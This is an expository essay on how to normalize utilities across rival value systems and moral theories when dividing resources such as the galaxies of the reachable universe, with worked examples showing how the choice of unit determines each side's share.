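# Normalizing utilities across rival value systems before dividing resources among them

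## Why rival value systems have no common unit

Normalizing utilities means putting the preferences of several people, or the verdicts of several moral theories, on one numerical scale, so that a decision-maker can weigh a gain by one person's or theory's standards against a loss by another's. Economists and philosophers have long puzzled over how to do this for people. The problem of doing it for theories is more recent and comes from work on moral uncertainty, which asks how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Both problems become pressing when someone must divide resources among claimants who disagree about what the resources are for.

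An extreme example of such a stock is the part of the universe that a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. Because space is expanding, even a light signal sent today would never reach anything farther away. The region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can now observe.

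*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on who should get which galaxies, sorts values into two broad groups. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or having the admiration of one's peers, can be fully satisfied with a limited amount of resources. "Exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, can absorb any amount, and doubling the resources doubles the value. The essay defines a person's values broadly, including decision procedures and opinions about how the values themselves ought to change. Calculating a division requires a narrower definition, so here a *value system* is a complete view of which outcomes are better than which others, and by how much. Its *weight* is the strength of its claim on the resources before its utilities are considered, which could be based on someone's credence in a moral theory, the number of people who hold a view, or their bargaining power. Its *share*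 is the fraction of the resources it ends up directing.

A value system's share of resources can differ greatly from its weight. In *The value of moral diversity*, the research organization Forethought gives a toy model in which an auction distributes the resources of space. One bidder in 10,000 is a "bodhisattva", who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing societies, and one in 10,000 is a "rival" with an equally large appetite for something incompatible. Everyone else is easygoing and cares mostly about the Milky Way. The easygoing majority bids up the price of nearby galaxies, while the bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap distant ones. The bodhisattvas therefore get close to half of everything, although they are only 0.01% of the bidders.

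Nobody in this model has to compare what a galaxy is worth to a bodhisattva with what it is worth to a rival, because the auction divides the galaxies and Forethought then scores the result by the bodhisattvas' standard alone. An arbiter who wants to give each value system its due can't leave the division to an auction or judge it by a single standard. The arbiter needs a list of the outcomes under consideration, the *option set*, and a number for how good each outcome is according to each value system. The problem is where those numbers come from.

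### How preferences over gambles become numbers

The standard way to construct a utility function comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their proof in 1947. It uses only a person's preferences, both over gambles and over guaranteed outcomes. These preferences must meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third (transitivity). For any outcome she ranks between two others, she finds some gamble on those two exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble into two others, with the same probability, never reverses her preference between them (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some numerical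 function of outcomes, her *utility function*.

The proof also shows how to assign utilities. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes two people who each control a galaxy, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. Suppose there is also a third galaxy that belongs to neither, with three possible uses: a society of maximal bliss, a society of perfect freedom, and a mixed society that gives up some of each. Suppose too that the hedonist is indifferent between getting the mixed society for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of bliss and a 40% chance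 of freedom. On a scale from 0 to 1, her utilities are then 1 for bliss, 0.6 for the mixed society and 0 for freedom. If the freedom lover is indifferent between the mixed society and a gamble with a 60% chance of freedom and a 40% chance of bliss, his utilities are 0 for bliss, 0.6 for the mixed society and 1 for freedom.

These numbers are informative about each person separately. For the hedonist, the step from freedom to the mixture is one and a half times the step from the mixture to bliss (0.6 against 0.4), and this is a fact about which gambles she would accept. The same reasoning applies to moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider a utilitarian view on which saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two others and otherwise saving no one. On that view, the step from saving no one to saving the one equals the step from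 saving the one to saving the other two.

The 0 and the 1, however, were chosen only for convenience. Replacing a utility function u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, multiplies the expected value of every gamble by a and then adds b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. Ratios of differences also stay the same, because b cancels in the subtraction and a cancels in the division. The two functions therefore represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings represent the same temperatures. Measurement theorists call this kind of scale an *interval scale*, which fixes how one difference compares with another but has no natural zero or unit.

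Some moral views rank actions but don't assign them quantities. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly one of them. According to Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but in their view it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

An interval scale of one party's utility does not show how its gains compare with anyone else's. *Stratified Utopia* defends a division in which exotic values get 99% of the cosmos and mundane values get 1%, on the grounds that each side then has 99% of what it could have had. Each side's 99% makes sense if it is measured from getting nothing, but the two figures don't show how the 1% missing on one side compares in importance with the 1% missing on the other. The essay allows that exotic values might have "objectively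 greater range", in which case they might deserve more. No fact about which gambles the two camps would accept could confirm or refute this claim about range, because it concerns the size of one camp's unit relative to the other's.

### What happens when someone adds the numbers anyway

The obvious way to combine several value systems is the *weighted sum rule*: multiply each system's utility for an option by the system's weight, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the score of option x is

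w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + …

We can apply this to the third galaxy. The hedonist and the freedom lover have equal weight, so we can leave the weights out. In the table below, the fourth column gives the freedom lover's utilities in a unit one tenth the size, which multiplies them by ten.

| Use of the galaxy | Hedonist | Freedom lover | Freedom lover, smaller unit | Sum, original units | Sum, after rewriting |
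|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | **1.2** | 6.6 |
| Freedom | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | **10** |

The mixed society wins in the original units, but freedom wins easily after the rewriting, even though the freedom lover would still accept and refuse the same gambles. Had the arbiter rewritten the hedonist's numbers instead, the totals would have been 10 for bliss, 6.6 for the mixture and 1 for freedom, so any of the three uses can win. The mixture wins only when the factor applied to the freedom lover's numbers is between two thirds and one and a half times the factor applied to the hedonist's.

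The ranking a weighted sum produces depends on the unit of each person's utilities but not on the zero. Adding 5 to all of the freedom lover's utilities adds 5 to every total and leaves the order unchanged, whereas multiplying them by ten has the same effect as giving him ten times the weight. Giving two value systems equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until somebody has fixed their units.

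Some arguments about dividing the cosmos avoid this problem. In another of Forethought's examples, a million people own a galaxy each, and each values simulated copies of herself a thousand times as much as some good that everybody values a little. If they all switch to producing the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something she values a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold improvement by her own standard. The calculation uses only each person's own scale, and because everyone gains, nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Deciding how to use the third galaxy does require that weighing, because any use that is better for the hedonist is worse for the freedom lover.

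### Moral theories in the place of persons

In work on moral uncertainty, the counterpart of utility is *choice-worthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given theory. The weighted sum rule is called *maximizing expected choice-worthiness*. It multiplies an option's choice-worthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds the results, and selects the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule wherever the theories share a common unit. Their main argument is that people already take expectations when they are uncertain about facts, and even about mathematics, so it would be arbitrary not to do the same for morality.

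One could avoid units altogether by following the theory one finds most credible, but this has serious drawbacks. *Stratified Utopia* points out that someone with 51% credence in exotic values and 49% in mundane ones would give every galaxy to the exotic side. The result also depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist view, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. If she follows the theory she finds most credible, she kills. She then learns that her credence in utilitarianism was split between two slightly different versions, at 30% each. Both versions favor killing, but the non-consequentialist view is now the theory she finds most credible, so she must refrain.

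In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, the weighted sum can recommend a compromise that the favorite-theory rule cannot. A doctor has equal credence in the view that chimpanzee welfare matters a good deal and the view that it does not matter at all. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, although she is certain that it is wrong. Like the mixed society in the table, this compromise is sensible only if "extremely wrong" on one view and "slightly wrong" on the other can be measured on a common scale, which MacAskill and colleagues openly assume at this stage of the argument.

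Rival value systems have no obvious common unit for comparing what is at stake. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2019) give the example of an act that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Total wellbeing would double, so total utilitarianism requires the act, while average utilitarianism forbids it. It is not obvious whether doing it is a worse mistake on the average view than failing to do it is on the total view, or even how to start finding out. The same problem arises if we know only Alice's and Bob's utility functions and ask whether her preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as his for beer over vodka.

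Comparing utilities between people and comparing choice-worthiness between moral theories are formally the same problem. If theories replace people, choice-worthiness replaces utility, and credences replace votes or population weights, a rule for social choice becomes a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Weighted utilitarianism, for example, becomes maximizing expected choice-worthiness. Methods from one field can therefore be used in the other. But the formal match hides at least one difference. A division of resources can wrong a person, but it is doubtful that it can wrong a theory, so a fairness argument for choosing a common scale for Alice and Bob may have no force between two kinds of utilitarianism.

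### Normalization and the decisions it requires

A *normalization* is a rule for choosing the unit of every value system at once, so that adding their utilities makes sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish two claims someone might make for such a rule. One is that it shows how the systems really compare. The other is that we ought to use it whatever the true comparison may be, for instance to stop a person with extremely strong preferences from dominating everyone else. Someone could also hold, more modestly, that there is no true comparison and that the rule only provides a workable scale.

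Whoever sets out to divide resources in this way has to make five decisions:

- whether the value systems allow any comparison at all, which several philosophers deny;
- which method to use: a shared anchor, the range from worst to best, the variance, rankings alone, or a bargaining rule that needs no common unit;
- which option set to measure over, since best, worst and average all depend on what is on the list;
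- which outcome to take as the *baseline*, the point from which gains count;
- how to guard against parties who misstate their utilities to get a larger share.

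## How a choice of scale becomes a share of resources

A simple example with two value systems and one unit of resources shows the effect of the choice of utility scale. System A directs a fraction x of the resources and System B directs the rest, 1 − x. A's utility equals its share, x, and B's utility equals the square root of its share, √(1−x). The two systems have equal weight. This report calls this invented example the *standard problem*. Its figures are calculated from the two utility functions, not taken from any published study.

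A's utility is linear in resources, so A is indifferent between getting half the stock for certain and tossing a coin for all of it. B has diminishing returns, so each additional unit of resources adds less than the one before. For B, getting a quarter of the stock for certain is as good as the coin toss, because √0.25 = 0.5.

Since the two systems have no common unit, the arbiter may multiply A's utilities by any positive number k. The weights are equal and drop out, so the weighted sum rule chooses x to maximize

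k·x + √(1−x)

Suppose B starts with everything and the arbiter moves resources to A a little at a time. Each small transfer adds k to the total for every unit moved. It also subtracts B's marginal utility, the rate at which B's utility changes with its share, which is 1/(2√(1−x)). This rate is 1/2 at the start and rises as B's share shrinks. The arbiter should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at √(1−x) = 1/(2k). B's share is then

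1 − x = 1/(4k²)

If k is 1/2 or less, even the first transfer costs B at least as much as it gains A, so B keeps everything.

| Factor k on A's utilities | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0% | 100% |
| 0.71 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 99.75% | 0.25% |

A twentyfold change in k takes A from nothing to 99.75% of the resources.

Setting k = 1 uses both functions as they stand, but the resulting division still depends on the units in which shares are measured, so k = 1 is not a neutral choice. If shares are written as percentages instead of fractions, A's utility runs from 0 to 100, and B's runs from 0 to √100, which is 10. A's numbers have grown a hundredfold and B's only tenfold, which is equivalent to setting k = 10 in the original problem. B's share therefore drops from 25% to 0.25%.

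### Why linear systems do not share

Now let B be linear as well, with utility 1 − x. The total becomes k·x + (1 − x), or 1 + (k − 1)·x. If k is greater than 1, the total rises with every transfer to A, so A gets everything. If k is less than 1, B gets everything. If k is exactly 1, every division gives the same total.

Normalizing does not help here. The utilities x and 1 − x are mirror images, so any method that treats the two systems alike gives them the same unit, and the result is the tie. Any difference in weight breaks the tie, so a system with 51% of the weight gets the whole stock, just as it would if the arbiter followed the most credible theory. With many linear systems, the one with the highest product of weight and k gets everything.

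*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) describes James, who can spend a fixed philanthropic budget on fighting poverty or on animal welfare. He has some credence in a theory on which animal suffering counts for little and some in a theory on which it counts for a lot. Fighting poverty is enormously better on the first theory, and animal welfare is enormously better on the second. The paper reports anecdotally that people in his position often want to split the money and dislike both extremes. Maximizing the credence-weighted sum of utilities can justify a split only if returns diminish on at least one of the theories, and arguably they don't in some such cases.

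One response is to switch to the Nash rule, which multiplies gains instead of adding them and splits the budget even when the theories are linear. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless think the weighted sum handles the case better. They suggest that either the theories in such cases are not really linear or splitting is not really better than going to an extreme. Someone who rejects both suggestions and wants linear theories to share the budget has to give up the weighted sum, because no value of k will produce the split.

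### How curvature links the unit to the share

A simple family of utility functions covers the continuous range from linear utility to strongly diminishing returns. Suppose system i has weight wᵢ and, when it holds an amount x, marginal utility kᵢ·x^(−η). The number η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Adding 1% more resources lowers marginal utility by about η percent. Linear utility has η = 0, and square-root utility has η = 1/2. With η = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. With η = 2, utility has the form −1/x and rises toward a ceiling.

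At the best division, the weighted marginal utilities of all the systems must be equal. If they were not, the arbiter could raise the total by moving some resources from a system where they add less to one where they add more. So there is some number λ such that, for every system,

wᵢ·kᵢ·xᵢ^(−η) = λ

Solving for xᵢ gives (wᵢ·kᵢ/λ)^(1/η). Since λ is the same for everyone, the shares are proportional to

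(wᵢ·kᵢ)^(1/η)

The exponent 1/η determines how much a disagreement about units matters. The table shows two systems with equal weight and equal η, where one system's k is ten times the other's.

| η | Ratio of shares | Larger share | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 1/2 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 1/10 | 10 billion to 1 | almost everything | 0.00000001% |

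If an arbiter gets the units wrong by a factor of ten, the disadvantaged system still gets about a quarter of the resources when η = 2, but only two of the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies when η = 1/10. The closer the systems are to linear, the more precisely the arbiter has to know the right units, and exactly linear systems leave no margin for error.

Differences in weight affect shares in the same way. If the units are equal and one system has twice the weight of the other, it gets four times the resources at η = 1/2 and only 1.41 times at η = 2. Shares match weights only at η = 1. Anyone who thinks a view with 30% of the weight should obviously get 30% of the resources is therefore either assuming logarithmic utilities or using a rule other than the weighted sum.

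Some evidence suggests that people's spending fits the logarithmic case. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people today typically behave as if they devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of good regardless of price, which is what logarithmic utility predicts. For example, they very rarely change how much they give when they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than they had thought. But this evidence comes from people with ordinary incomes making ordinary choices, and it may be a poor guide to how anyone would value the thousandth galaxy.

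### What changes when the stock is very large

When all the systems have the same η, their shares do not depend on how much there is to divide. In the standard problem the shares do depend on it, because A is linear and B is not. With R units instead of one, the arbiter still moves resources to A until B's marginal utility rises to k. B gets 1/(4k²) units however large R is, and A gets the rest.

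A case from Forethought has the same structure but concerns one person's spending. She values basic goods such as food and shelter at the square root of the dollars she spends on them, and simulations of herself at a constant 0.025 per dollar. She spends $400 on basics, because beyond that another dollar on them adds less than 0.025, and she spends the rest on simulations. That $400 is 4% of a $10,000 budget but only four parts in a trillion of a $100 trillion budget. The 0.025 comes from her own preferences, whereas an arbiter dividing resources between separate value systems has to choose the corresponding number.

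The effect is drastic at the scale of the cosmos. If resources are measured in galaxies and k is 1/2, B gets everything when there is only one galaxy to divide. When there are 20 billion, B still gets one and A gets the other 19,999,999,999.

Diminishing returns alone do not make B content with one galaxy. Its square-root utility has no upper limit, and is 1 with one galaxy but would be about 141,000 with all of them. Suppose instead that B is soon satisfied, with a utility from y galaxies of y/(1+y), which approaches a limit of 1. One galaxy then provides half of that limit, and 99 galaxies provide 99%. B's marginal utility is now 1/(1+y)², so maximizing the weighted sum gives B 1/√k − 1 galaxies. If a galaxy is worth one ten-thousandth of a unit to A, B gets 99 galaxies. If it is worth one ten-billionth, B gets 99,999. The unit has changed by a factor of a million, yet in both cases B has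 at least 99% of its maximum utility and A has more than 99.999% of the galaxies.

So an arbiter dividing an enormous stock between a linear view and a soon-satisfied one can be very unsure about the unit and still serve both well, unless the unit is extreme. If k is 1 or more, one galaxy for A counts for at least as much as everything B could ever gain, so B gets nothing.

Two such views could also reach a division like this by trading. Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical case with a majority who hold fairly common-sense moral views and a smaller group of total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its own utopia, the utilitarians settle every other accessible galaxy, and each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. The essay recommends ensuring that easily satisfied views get the small fraction of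 resources they need, since the other views would lose so little.

It also predicts that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will serve the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. Those preferences need not be admirable. Someone might want ever more blissful copies of himself, shrines to his own image, or galaxies to own as collector's items.

### Which views keep gaining from more galaxies

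Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a linear view. It holds that a second galaxy of flourishing lives adds as much value as the first. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) points out that, on a view like this, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The main theoretical argument for linearity is that only linear views are *separable* at large scales, which means that the value of what happens in one region does not depend on what exists elsewhere. Separability is appealing because it seems odd that the worth of a rescue on Earth should depend on how many happy people live in a distant galaxy.

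A bounded view, by contrast, sets a ceiling on value that no possible world can exceed. Forethought argues that most bounded views would not soon be satisfied. The natural version puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably vast, with many alien civilizations that we can't affect, so anything humanity does changes the total only slightly, and value is nearly linear over that small range.

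Suppose a view values a universe with n flourishing galaxies at n/(1+n), and that a trillion flourishing galaxies already exist beyond our reach. The 20-billionth galaxy we add is then worth only about 4% less than the first. Against a linear rival, maximizing the weighted sum gives this view all the resources or none, unless k falls within that 4% band.

A view can be satisfied soon only if it puts an upper limit on the value of the difference humanity makes, and that limit is low enough for us to get near it. Forethought considers such views implausible, partly because they violate *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level. This objection matters if weights are credences in moral theories, but much less if they reflect how many people hold a view, because an arbiter then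 has to give those people their due even if their view fails philosophical scrutiny.

A more recent proposal uses a different curve for value. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, William MacAskill suggests that the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar experiences exist. Each additional near-duplicate adds less value, and the total value from any one kind of experience is capped. He proposes this because most theories of population ethics imply that the best future consists almost entirely of copies of whichever life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources, and he finds that future impoverished.

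On the saturationist view, returns stay roughly linear until there are many very similar experiences, and each experience affects only a tiny part of the space of possible kinds. A saturationist who kept creating new kinds of experience could therefore presumably use many galaxies before returns fell much. How an arbiter should classify the view depends on how many kinds of experience are possible, which nobody knows.

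People with linear views may also become more common, or at least control more resources. Forethought argues that very rich people will quickly satisfy their other preferences, so any linear ones they have will determine most of their spending. People without linear preferences may also trade away most of their resources, because they have less to gain from risky bets such as swapping guaranteed resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens may already occupy. But Forethought also calls people's long-run preferences "massively uncertain."

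If linear views do come to dominate, an arbiter can satisfy the bounded ones with few resources, but the hardest part of the problem remains, which is dividing the rest among the linear views. According to Forethought, rival linear views have little to offer each other in trade, since what is best on one is unlikely to be nearly as good on another. Even views that look alike may be difficult to reconcile. Two people who both care about worship but pray to different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. When such views compete, maximizing the weighted sum gives all the remaining resources to one side, and if the weights are close, the choice of unit decides which.

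## Deciding whether two value systems can be compared at all

If the choice of unit can give one side all the resources, an arbiter will want to know whether any unit is correct. Several philosophers think none is. According to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman hold that what is at stake can never be compared across moral theories, and John Broome holds that it almost never can.

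### The case against comparison

In his 2012 book *Climate Matters*, Broome gives the example of a change in population size. Theories of value differ on how good or bad the change is, and each has its own units. Broome thinks these units may be unrelated, in which case nobody can calculate an expected value across the theories. "Most theories of value will be incomparable in this way," he writes.

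Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, gives figures for the earlier example of total and average utilitarianism. (MITE is his abbreviation for maximizing the credence-weighted sum across theories.) The population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion, and average happiness falls from x to x/2. Total happiness then rises by 6 billion times x, while the average falls by only x/2. If someone unsure between the two views uses these figures without normalizing them, she should favor the population increase unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. This seems crazy to Hedden.

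She could multiply the average view's utilities by some large number. If she has equal credence in the two views, a factor of 12 billion produces an exact tie. But if average happiness still falls by half, the average view prevails for any smaller population increase and the total view for any larger one. A different factor would move this crossover point, and neither theory determines where it should be.

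Outside evidence might settle whether two value systems can be compared, as it sometimes seems to with people. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we have some reason to think they suffer equally. Hedden doubts that any evidence could do this for theories. The feelings of people who hold the theories don't help much either. Two donors might be equally delighted when their causes receive money, but their delight doesn't measure how much good the money does by each donor's standards.

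The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has suggested using blame to compare theories. If two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against the act are equally strong under both. Hedden replies that theories can differ about blame for reasons unrelated to how strong the case against the act is. One theory might rule out all blame on the grounds that nobody has free will, and a consequentialist theory might recommend blame only where blaming has good effects.

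Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman conclude that an uncertain person should simply follow the theory she finds most credible, despite the drawbacks of that rule.

### Comparisons that seem obvious

Some comparisons between value systems are hard to deny. MacAskill and colleagues describe two utilitarian views that disagree only about whether animals count. On the view that counts them, an animal's life is worth half a human's.

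| Outcome | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, range equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The two middle columns give the natural comparison, on which a human life has the same value on both views. Someone who came to accept the wider view would conclude that more is at stake in the world than she had thought, but hardly that humans matter less. The last column implies that humans do matter less on the wider view, because it shrinks that view's unit until both views have the same distance between best and worst.

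MacAskill and colleagues also describe Sophie, who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She might have decided that family ties never added any value, which lowers the value of her family's welfare to that of strangers'. Or she might have decided that she has such ties to everybody, which raises the value of strangers' welfare to that of her family's. The two resulting forms of utilitarianism agree about every choice and every gamble, but more is at stake under the second. If that comparison makes sense, a moral theory includes more than its utility function, and the skeptics' argument from arbitrary units is incomplete. But much of the comparison's plausibility depends on Sophie's earlier view, which values strangers' welfare as the first new view does and her family's as the second does.

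Even very different theories may allow some comparison. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney considers killing an innocent person in a way that also prevents $1,000 of damage to a rich man's well-insured car. The killing seems more wrong on Kant's theory than preventing the damage is right on a utilitarian one. This judgment assumes that wrongs have at least a rough size on Kant's theory, which MacAskill and colleagues doubt. Even if we accept the judgment, it rules out only absurd exchange rates between the theories, and an arbiter dividing resources between linear value systems needs an exact rate.

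### What theories have in common

Tarsney proposes to compare theories class by class. A *comparability class* is a group of theories whose shared content is enough to fix how they compare. His main example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. Let p be her credence that only pleasure counts. On the other theory, one unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure. She can score an option as

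pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

If p is 0.6, five units of beauty count for as much as two units of pleasure. The calculation works because she has no doubt about the value of pleasure, which is the same on both theories.

That assumption can fail even when both theories mention pleasure. Clara might think that if value is an objective feature of the world, only pleasure has value. If value isn't objective, she might think it is whatever people care about, including beauty. Tarsney accepts that Clara would then have no obvious reason to treat a unit of pleasure as equally valuable on both theories.

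Two theories with nothing in common can sometimes be compared through a third. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who has some credence in a view that values only pleasure, some in a view that values only accomplishment, and some in a view that values both at a definite exchange rate. He can use that rate to compare the other two. Beth is unsure between the same two narrow views, but she is certain that if pleasure and accomplishment are both valuable, they are incomparable, so she has no rate to use. If one camp values only pleasure, another values only accomplishment, and neither gives any credence to a mixed view, an arbiter can compare them only by supplying her own exchange rate.

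In other cases the shared content only sets limits on how the two views compare. Tarsney imagines Simone, who is unsure between utilitarianism and a view that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's. The badly off might count for more on this view than on utilitarianism, or everyone else might count for less. If nothing in the view settles which, Tarsney thinks it may still be plausible that the badly off count for between one and two times as much on this view as on utilitarianism.

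This is enough for many decisions. Suppose Simone has equal credence in the two views and can give either ten units of wellbeing to someone badly off or a larger benefit to someone well off. She should help the badly off person if the larger benefit is less than 13.3 units, and the well off person if it is more than 15. Between those figures, the answer depends on an exchange rate that she doesn't have.

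Theories with absolute prohibitions can also form a class. In Tarsney's example, David is certain that an absolute prohibition applies whenever the chance of violating it is above 50%. He can kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but Thomas might be an innocent threat, someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. David isn't sure whether killing innocent threats is wrong. If he puts the chance that Thomas is innocent at 70% and the chance that killing innocent threats is wrong at 60%, and the two are independent, his chance of violating a prohibition is 42%. That is below the threshold, so he may kill Thomas. The method requires no common unit, but it works only because every theory David takes seriously includes the same threshold.

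Tarsney concedes that such classes may be few and small. He claims only that incomparability between distant theories is no reason to stop weighing similar ones. He also answers the objection that incomparability spreads because even a slight credence that incomparable values are at stake leaves an option's expected value undefined. An investor, he points out, could have the same slight suspicion about her own choices, and nobody infers that she can't compare financial returns.

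### When the decision-maker builds the scale

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr suggests that an uncertain person divide her credence among hypotheses about how much each option is worth, whichever theory is true, rather than among the theories themselves. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this works once the hypotheses share a unit, but asks how anyone could justify giving them one.

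He contrasts two people who are wondering whether to eat fish. Extani can't decide between W. D. Ross, who defended a plurality of basic duties, and the utilitarian Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher had left him a function to maximize, Extani would have no reason to think both functions used the same unit. Inti is unsure because her own intuitions conflict. If animal suffering is negligible, she rates eating the fish at 1 and going without at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, going without is still −1, but eating is −6. With equal credence in the two hypotheses, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and going without has −1, so she should go without. Inti can compare the hypotheses because she built both of them in a single unit.

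An arbiter who receives a utility function from each of several rival parties is in Extani's position. A donor whose own values conflict may be in Inti's position, so she can sometimes make comparisons that an arbiter between strangers can't.

Stefan Riedener's *constructivism* might allow comparisons even between theories whose contents have nothing in common, because it holds that comparisons depend on the people who need them. They result from ideal deliberation about what to do in light of one's uncertainty, guided by certain norms for forming beliefs. Jacob Ross had earlier suggested a similar practical method, starting from confident judgments about particular choices and working back to the exchange rates that would justify them.

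An arbiter could try this on the standard problem. If she is convinced that an even split of one unit is right, she is committed to a k of about 0.71. With 100 units, the same k gives System B half a unit and System A the other 99.5. If she finds this unacceptable, she has to revise one of her judgments or give up on a single k.

Tarsney objects that Ross's method doesn't explain why a given exchange rate holds. A constructivist can answer that the arbiter's deliberation makes it hold. But two arbiters might deliberate well and still reach different rates, and a camp that loses out could fairly ask why this arbiter's deliberation should bind it. The arbiter also needs firm opinions about how to divide resources in some cases before she has a common unit, although she wanted the unit to help her form such opinions.

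### Views that only rank, and views that forbid absolutely

Theories that only rank options are a problem for all these replies. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, calls a theory *merely ordinal* if any set of numbers in the right order represents it equally well. Suppose System B in the standard problem merely prefers larger shares to smaller ones. Its share and the square root of its share then represent its preferences equally well. But with k = 1, using the square root gives B 25% of the resources, while using the share itself makes every division equally good.

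*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* treats the lack of a common unit as the "easy" problem. The hard problem is posed by merely ordinal theories, which rank options but don't specify how much better one is than another. The paper rejects scoring options by their rank, because that commits a theory to sizes of difference it doesn't specify. It also questions whether any credible theory is merely ordinal. Someone with such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but she could not add that the bombing is much worse than either gift.

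The paper suggests representing such views with a set of utility functions and relying only on what all of them have in common. This suits a theory that gives some information about how much better one option is than another, but not a purely ordinal one. With purely ordinal theories, the usable decision rules exclude little more than options for which some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. When two systems each want more of the same stock, every division that uses all of it passes this test, so the test doesn't help the arbiter choose among them.

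Absolute prohibitions cause the opposite problem. If breaking one is infinitely bad, the loss stays infinite when multiplied by any positive weight, so the system with the prohibition overrides the others. David's threshold rule helps only among absolutists. Hedden adds that the expected-value framework can't properly represent theories on which some acts are *supererogatory*, meaning better than duty requires.

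### What a normalization is for

If the skeptics are right, no normalization can describe how value systems really compare, but one could still be useful. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalization might serve: describing the true comparison, deliberately correcting it, and putting systems on one scale when no true comparison exists. A rule can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

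A scale meant to report how two value systems really compare has to agree with the comparisons we are already confident about. Suppose an arbiter gives equal weight to the humans-only and all-sentient views and must save either ten humans or 80 animals. On the natural scale, saving the humans scores 10 on each view, for a total of 20, while saving the animals scores 0 and 40, so she saves the animals. If she uses the scale with equal ranges, the totals are 12 for the humans and 8 for the animals, so she saves the humans. This scale is wrong as a report because it makes a human life worth a fifth as much on the all-sentient view as on the humans-only view. Treating both views evenly doesn't justify that, because views can differ in how much is at stake. The three philosophers disagree about whether "equal say", the idea that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, is relevant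 to how theories really compare.

A correction applies when the arbiter accepts a comparison but must still decide whether to act on it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and puts her remaining credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Under the natural comparison, a life has the same value on both views, so her one-in-a-million credence is enough to rule out any lie that would save fewer than about 10⁹⁴ lives. This is an example of *fanaticism*, in which a system with very little weight decides the outcome because, on that system, the stakes are enormous.

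A correction succeeds if it prevents this without taking away the influence of views that assign high stakes for good reason. It also needs a reason to depart from the true comparison. Fairness may be such a reason when the comparison is between people, but hardly when it is between theories. If the all-sentient view is right about animals, shrinking its unit makes the arbiter less responsive to what is at stake.

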